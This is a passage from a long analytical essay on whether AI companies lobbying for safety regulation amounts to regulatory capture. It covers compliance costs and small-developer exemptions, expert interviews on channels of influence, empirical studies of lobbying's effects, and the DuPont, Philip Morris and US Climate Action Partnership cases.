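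Fixed costs are the simplest case. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost each AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for a company that takes in $50 million.

Now suppose the small company closes and the large one wins all its customers, keeping half of the extra revenue as profit. The large company gains $25 million and pays $10 million, so it is $15 million a year better off. It would break even if it won only 40% of the customers. Hviid and Olczak (2016), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, similarly find that in many standard models of competition between a few firms, a firm can profit from higher fixed costs even if its own rise by more than its rivals' do.

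An exemption for companies with less than, say, $500 million in revenue reverses the result. The small company pays nothing and stays in business, while the large one loses $10 million. Anthropic says that transparency rules should exempt smaller developers. This is a good answer to the charge that it wants to crush start-ups, because a company with that aim would not ask for the exemption.

However, a large AI company may offer to exempt small developers because a bill couldn't pass otherwise, rather than out of generosity. Stigler found that small firms usually benefit from regulation because they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import limits, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%.

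An exemption for smaller firms can also stop protecting them over time. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many proposals base their threshold on the features of a model instead of the size of the company. The most advanced models of one year are ordinary a few years later, so a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would rather regulate frontier companies as a whole.

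Some legal duties hurt particular rivals regardless of their size. Ball points out that developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, often can't monitor how people use the models. They also can't guarantee that users won't remove the safeguards. A law that required both would burden Anthropic fairly little, because it keeps Claude's weights to itself, but it could stop an open developer with billions in revenue from releasing anything. Whether this would be capture depends on how dangerous open release is. If published weights could help someone build a biological weapon, the burden would fall on the developers whose releases create the risk. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the risks they added, though he said this could change.

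Economists writing in ProMarket report that, across the American economy, larger firms are significantly more likely than smaller ones to lobby for tougher rules that impose fixed costs. This is a reason to expect some commercial motive when a large AI company asks for compliance duties. But these duties may have little effect on competition at the frontier. One economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A start-up that can raise $1 billion to train a model can probably raise another $10 million for compliance. Fixed costs matter more to developers of cheaper models, whom an exemption can protect.

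### Detail that officials cannot check

Companies can also gain influence, even without lying, by supplying more information than officials can handle. Nothing limits how much a company may send to an agency drafting a rule. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that Congress and the courts have failed to make participants filter what they submit, so the safest course for them is to send too much. As a result, many decisions become so technical that only well-informed insiders can follow them.

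There is little sign of it in AI so far. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned it, citing the many companies that commented on NIST's guidance for managing AI risks. The experts complained much more often that companies say too little, for example about their training data. But a former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more of.

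Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety research could itself have this effect. They examine how technical work changes the law that a company faces, and their best example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous, which supports letting them make voluntary promises of the form "if a model reaches this level, we will add these protections". They also describe the science of testing as young, which is a reason to delay binding rules. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had called the science "nascent" the year before. Companies then fund more research, which makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary promises look more adequate.

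Yew and Judge see a similar risk in methods that use one AI system to supervise another, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI. If no person checks the outputs, it may be harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. They cite a European Parliament document that said the method "ensures" a model follows its rules, which no current training method can do.

Yew and Judge don't argue that the safety methods fail, and the companies' two claims about testing are compatible, because a test can measure one ability well while the field is still immature. Yew and Judge show that safety work can help a company avoid strict rules, but not that companies do the work for this reason, so their argument would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. It also applies less well to Anthropic now that the company wants governments to verify its claims.

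### Thinking like the industry

Engstrom (2013) contrasts older theories of capture based on interests with a newer one based on beliefs. In the older theories, a few companies with a lot at stake out-organise a public whose members each have little at stake. In the newer theory, called cultural capture, officials come to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, a legal scholar, developed this idea for financial regulation in Carpenter and Moss's book, arguing that regulators may side with people they identify with, know socially, or see as having higher status.

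Cultural capture is hard to detect because an official who agrees with a company may simply have heard a good argument. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought officials identify with the AI industry as regulators once did with finance, but in seven interviews experts worried about status. One said politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date. A safety-minded company might gain even more from status than its rivals, since officials who see it as the responsible one may check its proposals less carefully.

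Companies can also influence officials through the researchers who advise them. At an academic conference on AI ethics, one interviewee once asked a group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, raises the same worry about Anthropic. The company's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and much of that money could go to organisations meant to monitor AI companies.

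Such money can matter even if it changes nobody's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can fund people who already hold convenient views instead of paying anyone to adopt them. If donors with Anthropic shares mostly support researchers who think well of Anthropic's approach, those researchers will publish more and officials will hear from them more often, even if each researcher is independent. But it would be hard to call this capture by the company, since the donors are individuals and the company might not direct their giving.

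### What the experts feared most

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None of the participants then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which participants identified each channel of influence as important.

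| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, dinners, events and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and working with researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to expertise or prestige | 7 |
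| Media capture | Sponsored content and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These counts show what a small, non-random group of experts had noticed, which may differ from what works. The interviews also took place before AI companies and investors put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs and similar groups, so donations would probably rank higher today.

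Most of the experts didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of the two reasoned that AI developers' products had yet to succeed commercially, which is no longer a good reason.

Carpenter calls influence that weakens regulation "corrosive capture." Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave several European examples. Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Other companies tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models, or to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. The AI Now Institute's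 *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* gives a similar account of the United States. It argues that the government let industry expertise lead its approach to AI safety, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models.

A safety-minded company may be most likely to weaken the rules by asking Congress to require what it already does. One of the former staffers thought large companies might want this because it would cost them little and force competitors up to the same level. The public would gain if the company's practices were good and its competitors' were worse. But the law would require nothing more of the company, and if it also preempted state laws, states couldn't require more either. A company could sincerely defend such a law as a big improvement on having none.

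### The accusations

In 2023, Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused leading developers of using fears about AI to win rules that would shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues list both among the corporate figures whose accusations "seem to serve their own interests", since Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and Meta was then releasing its models openly. They also cite research on Boston's taxi market, where talk of capture helped make deregulation look legitimate, so accusing others of capture can also be a way to lobby. But having an interest in the outcome doesn't make the accusers wrong or Anthropic's proposals bad.

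David Sacks made much the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Congress had passed no AI safety law that the company could have captured, so at the federal level he could only have been describing an attempt. Public evidence can't settle his claim that this was a deliberate strategy, because the claim is about intent. Anthropic's support for exempting small developers is evidence that it didn't want to burden start-ups, but provides little evidence about whether it wanted to burden large rivals or those that release open models.

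Some academics make a more general case that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that the field has "enormous potential" for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high, and a few large firms dominate it. The paper therefore supports caution about safety rules, and it reviews several proposed remedies without finding them adequate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would avoid the problem by writing few new laws about AI. He thinks courts can apply existing law on fraud, negligence and contracts, and that special rules for a new technology tend to entrench existing companies.

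If Dickinson is right, a careful company does harm by asking for an AI law, even if its intentions are good. His argument is most convincing for harms that courts can remedy afterwards, and much less so for the catastrophes that safety-minded companies warn about, because no court could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

Critics on the left mostly object to companies keeping the rules weak. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 articles about three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The AI Accountability Lab presents these cases as evidence of a growing threat to the rule of law. Journalists do often report behaviour that fits these patterns, but the count doesn't measure how often that behaviour changed a policy for the worse, which Carpenter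 and Moss would want to know.

One side complains that AI companies want too much regulation, and the other that they want too little. Both could be right about different companies, or about different clauses of one bill. For example, a company might want strict duties for developers who publish their weights and light ones for everyone else.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. The alleged agreement resembles the last of Stigler's four benefits. If the leading companies all slowed down together, each could spend less on development without falling behind the others, and customers would wait longer for better products. But several executives can publicly support a slowdown without having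 agreed to one.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. A waiver could help companies share information about dangerous models. But it would also be a favour that only the state can grant, and outsiders would find it hard to check that the companies talked only about safety. Ball suggests that a government agency or an independent body could pass safety information between the companies instead, which would give them less reason to meet privately.

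## How much does lobbying change policy?

The vacuum argument and the fear of capture hold only if a company's lobbying changes what the government does. If it rarely does, a careful company loses little by staying out and does little harm by taking part. Researchers have tried for decades to measure the effect, and most of their estimates are smaller than corporate spending on lobbying would suggest.

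### Why the effect is hard to measure

Companies choose when to lobby, and their reasons for lobbying often also affect whether they succeed. *The Market for Political Influence* matches lobbying records to federal contracts. Between 2008 and 2014, companies that lobbied received $63 in contracts for every dollar they spent on it, and Lockheed Martin and Raytheon received over $600. But a company that builds fighter jets would have large contracts, and a reason to lobby, even if lobbying did nothing. As the paper acknowledges, the $63 therefore reflects both the effect of lobbying and differences in which companies choose to lobby.

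A company's choice of which bills to lobby for can also hide a real effect. Suppose lobbying adds 10 percentage points to any bill's chance of passing, and a company lobbies only for bills that would otherwise have a 20% chance, leaving alone those with a 50% chance. The bills it lobbies for will pass 30% of the time and the others 50%, so its lobbying will look harmful. Campaign donations raise the same problem. Donors will seem to have bought votes if they give to legislators who already agree with them, and to have wasted their money if they give to wavering ones.

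Experiments avoid selection bias because researchers choose at random which officials hear from a lobbyist. But nobody can randomly assign a company's whole Washington operation, so the clearest evidence is about small interventions, such as a single email. Studies of whole bills have to rely on more assumptions.

### Who won on 98 issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted to avoid studying only famous fights. They sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped the participants into 214 sides by shared goal,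 and followed every issue for about four years.

An organisation's resources were almost no help in predicting whether it would get what it wanted. The correlations between success and measures such as lobbying spending and campaign contributions were all below 0.1, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. When two sides opposed each other on an issue, the side with more resources won about half the time.

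| Resource | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials | 56% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 45% |

None of these percentages differs significantly from 50%. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win at least 60% of the time. But they could compare lobbying spending on only 64 issues, and with so few, a true rate of 60% could easily produce the 52% they observed. The study does rule out the idea that the bigger spender nearly always wins.

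The side that wanted no change did much better. Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four.

Resources may also matter more than these figures suggest. Opposing sides tended to be evenly matched, partly because a strong push for change leads opponents to mobilise. Rich and poor groups often worked together, and because everyone on a side gets the same result, any advantage of being rich is hard to detect. For example, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on calls recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to their coalition, and still lost. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so an industry that won twenty years ago only has to defend what it has.

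Some influence doesn't show up in votes or outcomes. One lobbyist complained that an ally in Congress had voted as the lobbyist wanted but would not press his colleagues to do the same. The lobbyist thought the ally held back because he hoped to raise money from high-tech companies.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts these results with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of leading interest groups affect government policy. The foundation's explanation is that total spending on the two sides cancels out, while a few long-established groups keep getting the policies they want. If so, Anthropic could double its lobbying budget without gaining the influence of the Chamber of Commerce. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found that sides with more members of *Fortune* magazine's list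 of the 25 most powerful lobbying groups were no more likely to win. Groups on the list opposed each other on 17 of the issues, which would hide some of their influence.

The study is also old, with fieldwork that ended years before super PACs existed. Its sample probably includes too few of the small regulatory matters that companies leave to lawyers and engineers.

### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

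The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped America's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago.

Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated the effect of this lobbying. They first had to work out which companies expected to gain from the bill and which expected to lose. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that they used bets people placed in 2009 and 2010 on whether the bill would pass. If a company's share price tended to rise with the odds of passage, investors thought the bill would help the company, and if the price tended to fall, they thought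 the bill would hurt it.

Meng and Rode combined this information with lobbying records and found that companies expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain, a difference that the earlier contest formula leaves out. They then used a game-theoretic model to calculate that the combined lobbying by both sides reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

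They value this at $60 billion in expected climate damage, or more than $4 billion per percentage point. So lobbying that only modestly changes a bill's chances can still do great good or harm if the bill is important enough. Similarly, anyone who thinks an AI safety law would prevent a catastrophe should care about even a one- or two-point change in the law's chances of passing.

The 13-point estimate is less certain than it looks. Meng and Rode had no similar bill without lobbying to use as a comparison, so they relied on a model of how companies decide how much to spend on lobbying. The estimate also covers only one bill, which was unusually expensive for some industries.

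### What access buys

People often donate to campaigns in the hope of getting an official's attention. Kalla and Broockman tested whether this works in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 congressional offices to ask for meetings with some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. The emails to a random third of the offices described them as "local campaign donors", and the other emails described them as "local constituents".

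The donors met the representative or the chief of staff in 12.5% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the constituents, even though the email didn't say that the donors had given to that representative. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but these meetings took place at only eight offices for the donors and three for the constituents, so its true size could be much smaller or larger. About half of the offices in each group granted a meeting of some kind, and donors were no more likely to get one, so the word "donors" mainly affected how senior an official they met.

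A meeting with a senior official is an opportunity to influence policy, but it may change nothing. Nine representatives later cosponsored the bill, in equal proportions from the two groups. Nine is too few to show whether better access made a difference.

Political donors might not get special treatment everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to cities in five states and found no evidence that officials favoured donors. But the law requires officials to answer such requests, so the finding may not apply to legislators choosing whom to meet.

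Clients value access. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator leaves office, lobbyists who once worked for that senator lose 24% of their revenue. The loss is larger when the senator sat on powerful committees. These lobbyists know as much about policy as they did the day before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection. However, the lost revenue measures what clients would pay for the connection, and they may have overestimated what it could do for them. The lobbyists also keep about three-quarters of their revenue, presumably because of their expertise and their other contacts.

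*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four experiments testing whether lobbyists can change the positions of the legislators they reach. The experiments took place in two state legislatures, with three people who already lobbied there. In one, a veterans' advocate briefed legislators in person on randomly chosen bills. The legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% of bills in the control group. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The information didn't make legislators any more likely to tweet, and in the last experiment none of them did.

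These results are weaker evidence against lobbying's influence than they first appear. In two of the email experiments, every legislator received the request to tweet and only the accompanying research sheet was assigned at random, so those experiments tested the sheet, not the request. The veterans' experiment was so small that it could have missed a rise in support of nearly three percentage points. All four experiments also concerned proposals that had already been drafted. They suggest that lobbyists struggle to win over large numbers of legislators late in the process, but a lobbyist who helps an ally write a bill might still have a large effect. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying mostly helps legislators do what they already want to do.

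Camp and colleagues also had a nonpartisan legislative staffer give the same briefings on veterans' bills. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills he covered, and the researchers conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. But the staffer happened to be assigned some of the more popular bills. After adjusting for this, his estimated effect falls to four percentage points, which could be due to chance. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found a larger effect, however, so the conclusion is still plausible. If it is right, a safety-minded company might persuade more legislators by helping a neutral body such as CAISI brief Congress than by sending its own lobbyists.

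*Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates how lobbying affects votes in Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. It finds modest effects that move legislators slightly toward the opinions of their own districts. The paper uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for contact with lobbyists, so it may miss groups that lobby without giving money.

### Comments on agency rules

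Agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a draft rule, so companies may have more influence there than in Congress. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on AI policy, summarises earlier research on the influence of comments. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence on the final rules. One of these studies, from 2006, found that only businesses influenced what the rules said.

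In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, described by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love checked whether agencies changed the binding text of a rule when they cited a comment. About two-thirds of the time, they didn't. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, which Love thinks they did to defend their rules in court. A company whose comment is discussed at length in a final rule may therefore have had no effect on the rule. Even when the text does change, the agency might have made the same change without the comment.

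Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rules. They split the rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. But rules that attract many comments may differ from other rules in ways that also lead to more revision. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on.

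Agencies also seem more willing to clarify a rule than to change its substance. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* presents a study by Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University, who found that requests for clearer language led to changes more than half the time, while substantive requests did so much less often. The distinction may matter less for AI, because clarifying what counts as a new model could determine whether a company has to test it.

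Studies of comments miss what happens before the draft appears. Sant’Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies make many of their most important decisions at that earlier stage, when they are most open to alternatives and most need information from outsiders. Agencies sometimes skip the comment period entirely. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of Trump's second term, and found that the agencies had issued 182 of them without public comment. Minovi writes for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the administration. When an agency skips this step, private contact with its officials becomes more valuable, and opponents have no public record of what a company asked for.

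### Winning new rules and defending old ones

A company that wants Congress to impose new duties has a harder task than one that wants Congress to do nothing. cainhillier's blog post on AI lobbying, *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, cites research by the political scientist Christine Mahoney. Among American lobbyists defending existing policy, 81% reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change.

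Baumgartner and colleagues' data suggest that money also helps defenders of existing policy more than it helps those seeking change. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the side seeking change had far more resources, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. It changed on only one of the seven issues where the defenders had far more resources. These are very few cases, but they fit Meng and Rode's finding that the companies opposing the climate bill lobbied more effectively than its supporters.

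cainhillier concludes that groups opposed to strict AI rules have a significant advantage, because they are defending the current light-touch approach. This is right about new federal duties. But on preemption, the same groups are asking Congress to change the law, and supporters of state AI rules are defending what already exists. A safety-minded company's lobbying is therefore likely to be more effective when it protects state laws than when it asks for a federal one. The White House could offset some of this advantage, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that presidents are an important source of policy change.

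When policy does change, it tends to change a lot. After four years, Baumgartner and colleagues counted more than twice as many significant changes as modest ones. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues lasted at least six years. A company that wants a new law should therefore expect to fail for years and then, if it is lucky, have a short period in which Congress settles most of the details. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that policymakers are open to AI rules only during a limited window, though it doesn't show whether that window is open now.

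Strong evidence sometimes overcomes the advantage of existing policy. In one of the 98 cases, a report showed that cutting the sulphur in petrol would reduce harmful car emissions far more than other changes, such as redesigning engines. Environmentalists and carmakers supported a rule requiring the cut, and oil refiners struggled to argue against it. An AI company with equally clear evidence of a danger might achieve more by publishing that evidence than by hiring more lobbyists.

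Supporters can also change a bill so that fewer companies oppose it. emLab suggests that a climate bill would be more likely to pass if it gave free emission permits to carefully chosen companies. In an AI law, exemptions or later deadlines could also reduce opposition, but each might make the law less protective.

### Obscure issues and prominent ones

Lobbyists are most likely to get everything they want on narrow issues. In Mahoney's research, as cainhillier reports it, 60% of American lobbyists fully achieved their goals on niche issues, 33% on issues affecting a large sector, and 7% on issues affecting the whole system. The share was also lower on issues with more press coverage, falling from 40% on issues with no news stories to zero on those with more than 50. The figures come from only 65 cases, and some lobbyists on big issues may have fallen short because they asked for more.

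Baumgartner and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between an issue's prominence and whether policy changed. The two results are compatible. Congress may act on prominent issues as often as on obscure ones, but prominent issues involve so many groups that none gets exactly what it asked for.

An AI company probably has more influence over the details of a rule than over whether the rule exists. Whether to regulate AI at all is a prominent issue, and any one company is a small part of that debate. The definition of an adequate safety test gets much less attention, and few outsiders can help write it. If so, defenders of lobbying have a weaker case when they say a careful company can help get a safety law passed, and critics have more reason to fear that the company will shape the details in its own favor. But the same influence could let a careful company fix an unworkable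 test or remove a loophole that a rival had requested.

Anthropic may reduce its own influence over the details of AI law by funding Public First Action to draw attention to the AI debate. If the group succeeds, more organizations and journalists will follow what Congress writes, and Anthropic will find it harder to get exactly the law it wants. A company that only wanted to shape the rules quietly would have little reason to fund that attention. However, public attention to a bill doesn't always extend to its definitions and technical standards, so Anthropic could still have considerable influence over those.

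## What happened when firms in other industries backed rules for themselves?

Companies rarely ask the government to regulate them, so individual cases are more informative here than the average effect of lobbying. DuPont came to support limits on chemicals that destroy ozone, and Philip Morris asked for federal regulation of tobacco. A coalition of large companies proposed a cap on carbon emissions. The crypto exchange FTX promoted a bill on crypto trading shortly before it went bankrupt.

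### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists at the University of California warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs. The company promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but it told Congress it was safe to wait two or three years for the research. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association to resist them. DuPont later said it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, leaving time to settle the science first.

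British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, two DuPont employees modelled the effects of growing CFC production and concluded that it would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 the company announced that it supported international limits.

DuPont also stood to make money from restrictions on CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers had turned against CFC aerosols in the 1970s, which left factories with spare capacity and kept prices flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified some substitutes but stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were available. The company expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill or capital to make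 them. But this market would exist only if governments restricted CFCs.

DuPont asked for less than regulators wanted. Its scientists recommended holding CFC production at existing levels, while EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to switch to substitutes, rather than the ten the EPA wanted. The company also preferred a treaty to a stricter American law, and its support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

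In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. DuPont supported the treaty but continued to say the science didn't justify immediate reductions. A hostile Greenpeace report, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's statement that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week or so DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000.

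The public benefited from DuPont's decision, which INSEAD (2026), a business school case study, credits with speeding up the industry's transformation and helping the ozone layer heal, as scientists documented 30 years later. DuPont itself gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers would have made as CFCs became scarce. It also passed a law that would eventually ban the most widely used substitute, although DuPont had argued that such chemicals were necessary for the transition. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them at all.

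DuPont's support probably helped. Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty needed public alarm, scientific evidence and commercial incentives. But the company took 12 years after the first warning to change its position, and governments protected the ozone layer partly by going further than it asked. If they had treated DuPont's proposal as the most industry could bear, they would have frozen CFC production instead of ending it.

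### Philip Morris and the FDA

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power. Soon afterwards Philip Morris announced that it now wanted tobacco regulation, saying that clear rules would make its business more predictable.

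Lawsuits against the industry forced Philip Morris to release millions of pages of internal documents, so we know far more about its reasons than about DuPont's. McDaniel and Malone examined about 3,000 relevant documents for *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). The company had held 12 focus groups to find out which explanations for its new support for regulation people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, and the company made predictability one of its main messages.

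Executives gave their board a different explanation. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, said that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris look like a normal, legitimate company. In the company's polling, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write milder rules than a later Democratic one.

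Competitors saw another motive for Philip Morris's support of the bill, which was to protect its market lead. The company sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*, an opinion column. Limits on advertising and new products make it harder for smaller brands to catch up. Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called the proposal the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for rival R.J. Reynolds called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades".

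Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model legislation, and its lobbyists gave members of Congress wording for bills. The company preferred two bills introduced in 2001 but tried to hide how much it supported them. When one of its lawyers admitted the preference to a trade publication, a public relations adviser replied that he "would still not concede the obvious". The company's chief lobbyist told Senate staff that Philip Morris would do everything it could to kill any bill that repealed a preemption clause courts had read as blocking some lawsuits against the industry.

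Congress did not pass a law until 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) notes that similar bills had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008. The final law differed considerably from what Philip Morris had wanted in 2001.

| What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|
| No power for the FDA to eliminate nicotine | Let the FDA reduce nicotine, but not to zero |
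| Text warnings on 25% of the pack | Required large graphic warnings on the front and back |
| Continued use of words such as "light" | Banned these words unless the FDA approved them |
| Approval of less risky products based on the benefit to individual smokers | Required a benefit to the health of the whole population |
| Continued federal preemption | Let states restrict more cigarette marketing, but preempted their rules on the product itself |

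Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, endorsed the law anyway. It evidently valued regulation enough to accept several terms that it had opposed.

Public health experts disagreed about whether the compromise was worthwhile. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which supported the bill, argued that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year while escaping the FDA rules that applied to other products. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, thought health groups had given away too much, because the law exempted products already on the market by February 2007 from approval and left menthol cigarettes legal. It also gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, although under the global tobacco treaty's guidelines, governments should keep the industry off such bodies. Glantz and colleagues pointed out that advocates had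 negotiated the main terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and didn't ask for more after the 2008 election.

They also feared that Philip Morris would benefit from calling its cigarettes "FDA regulated". The company's own research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). The 2009 law tried to prevent this by forbidding companies to suggest in advertising that the FDA endorses their products.

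The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that the share of American adults who smoke fell from 20.6% in 2009 to 11.5% in 2021. But smoking had already been declining for decades, and taxes, smoke-free laws and e-cigarettes also contributed, so it's hard to say how much of the fall came from the FDA's new powers. The agency was slow to use some of them. Reynolds and other manufacturers sued over its first graphic warnings, a court struck them down in 2012, and cigarette packs still had none fifteen years after the law passed. Philip Morris kept nearly half of the cigarette market into the early 2020s, although that market was shrinking.

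The law was probably better for public health than no FDA authority over tobacco. It was also good for Philip Morris, and health groups might have won a stronger law if they had waited or bargained harder. So when a safety-minded AI company and a public interest group agree on a bill, it's worth asking whether the group would still accept the terms if the politics had changed since the negotiations.

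### The US Climate Action Partnership

In January 2007, chief executives and the leaders of large environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP. They asked Congress to cap greenhouse gas emissions through tradable permits, an approach known as cap and trade. Members included BP, Duke Energy, Caterpillar and the aluminium producer Alcoa. USCAP had 32 members by the end of 2008, according to the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley.

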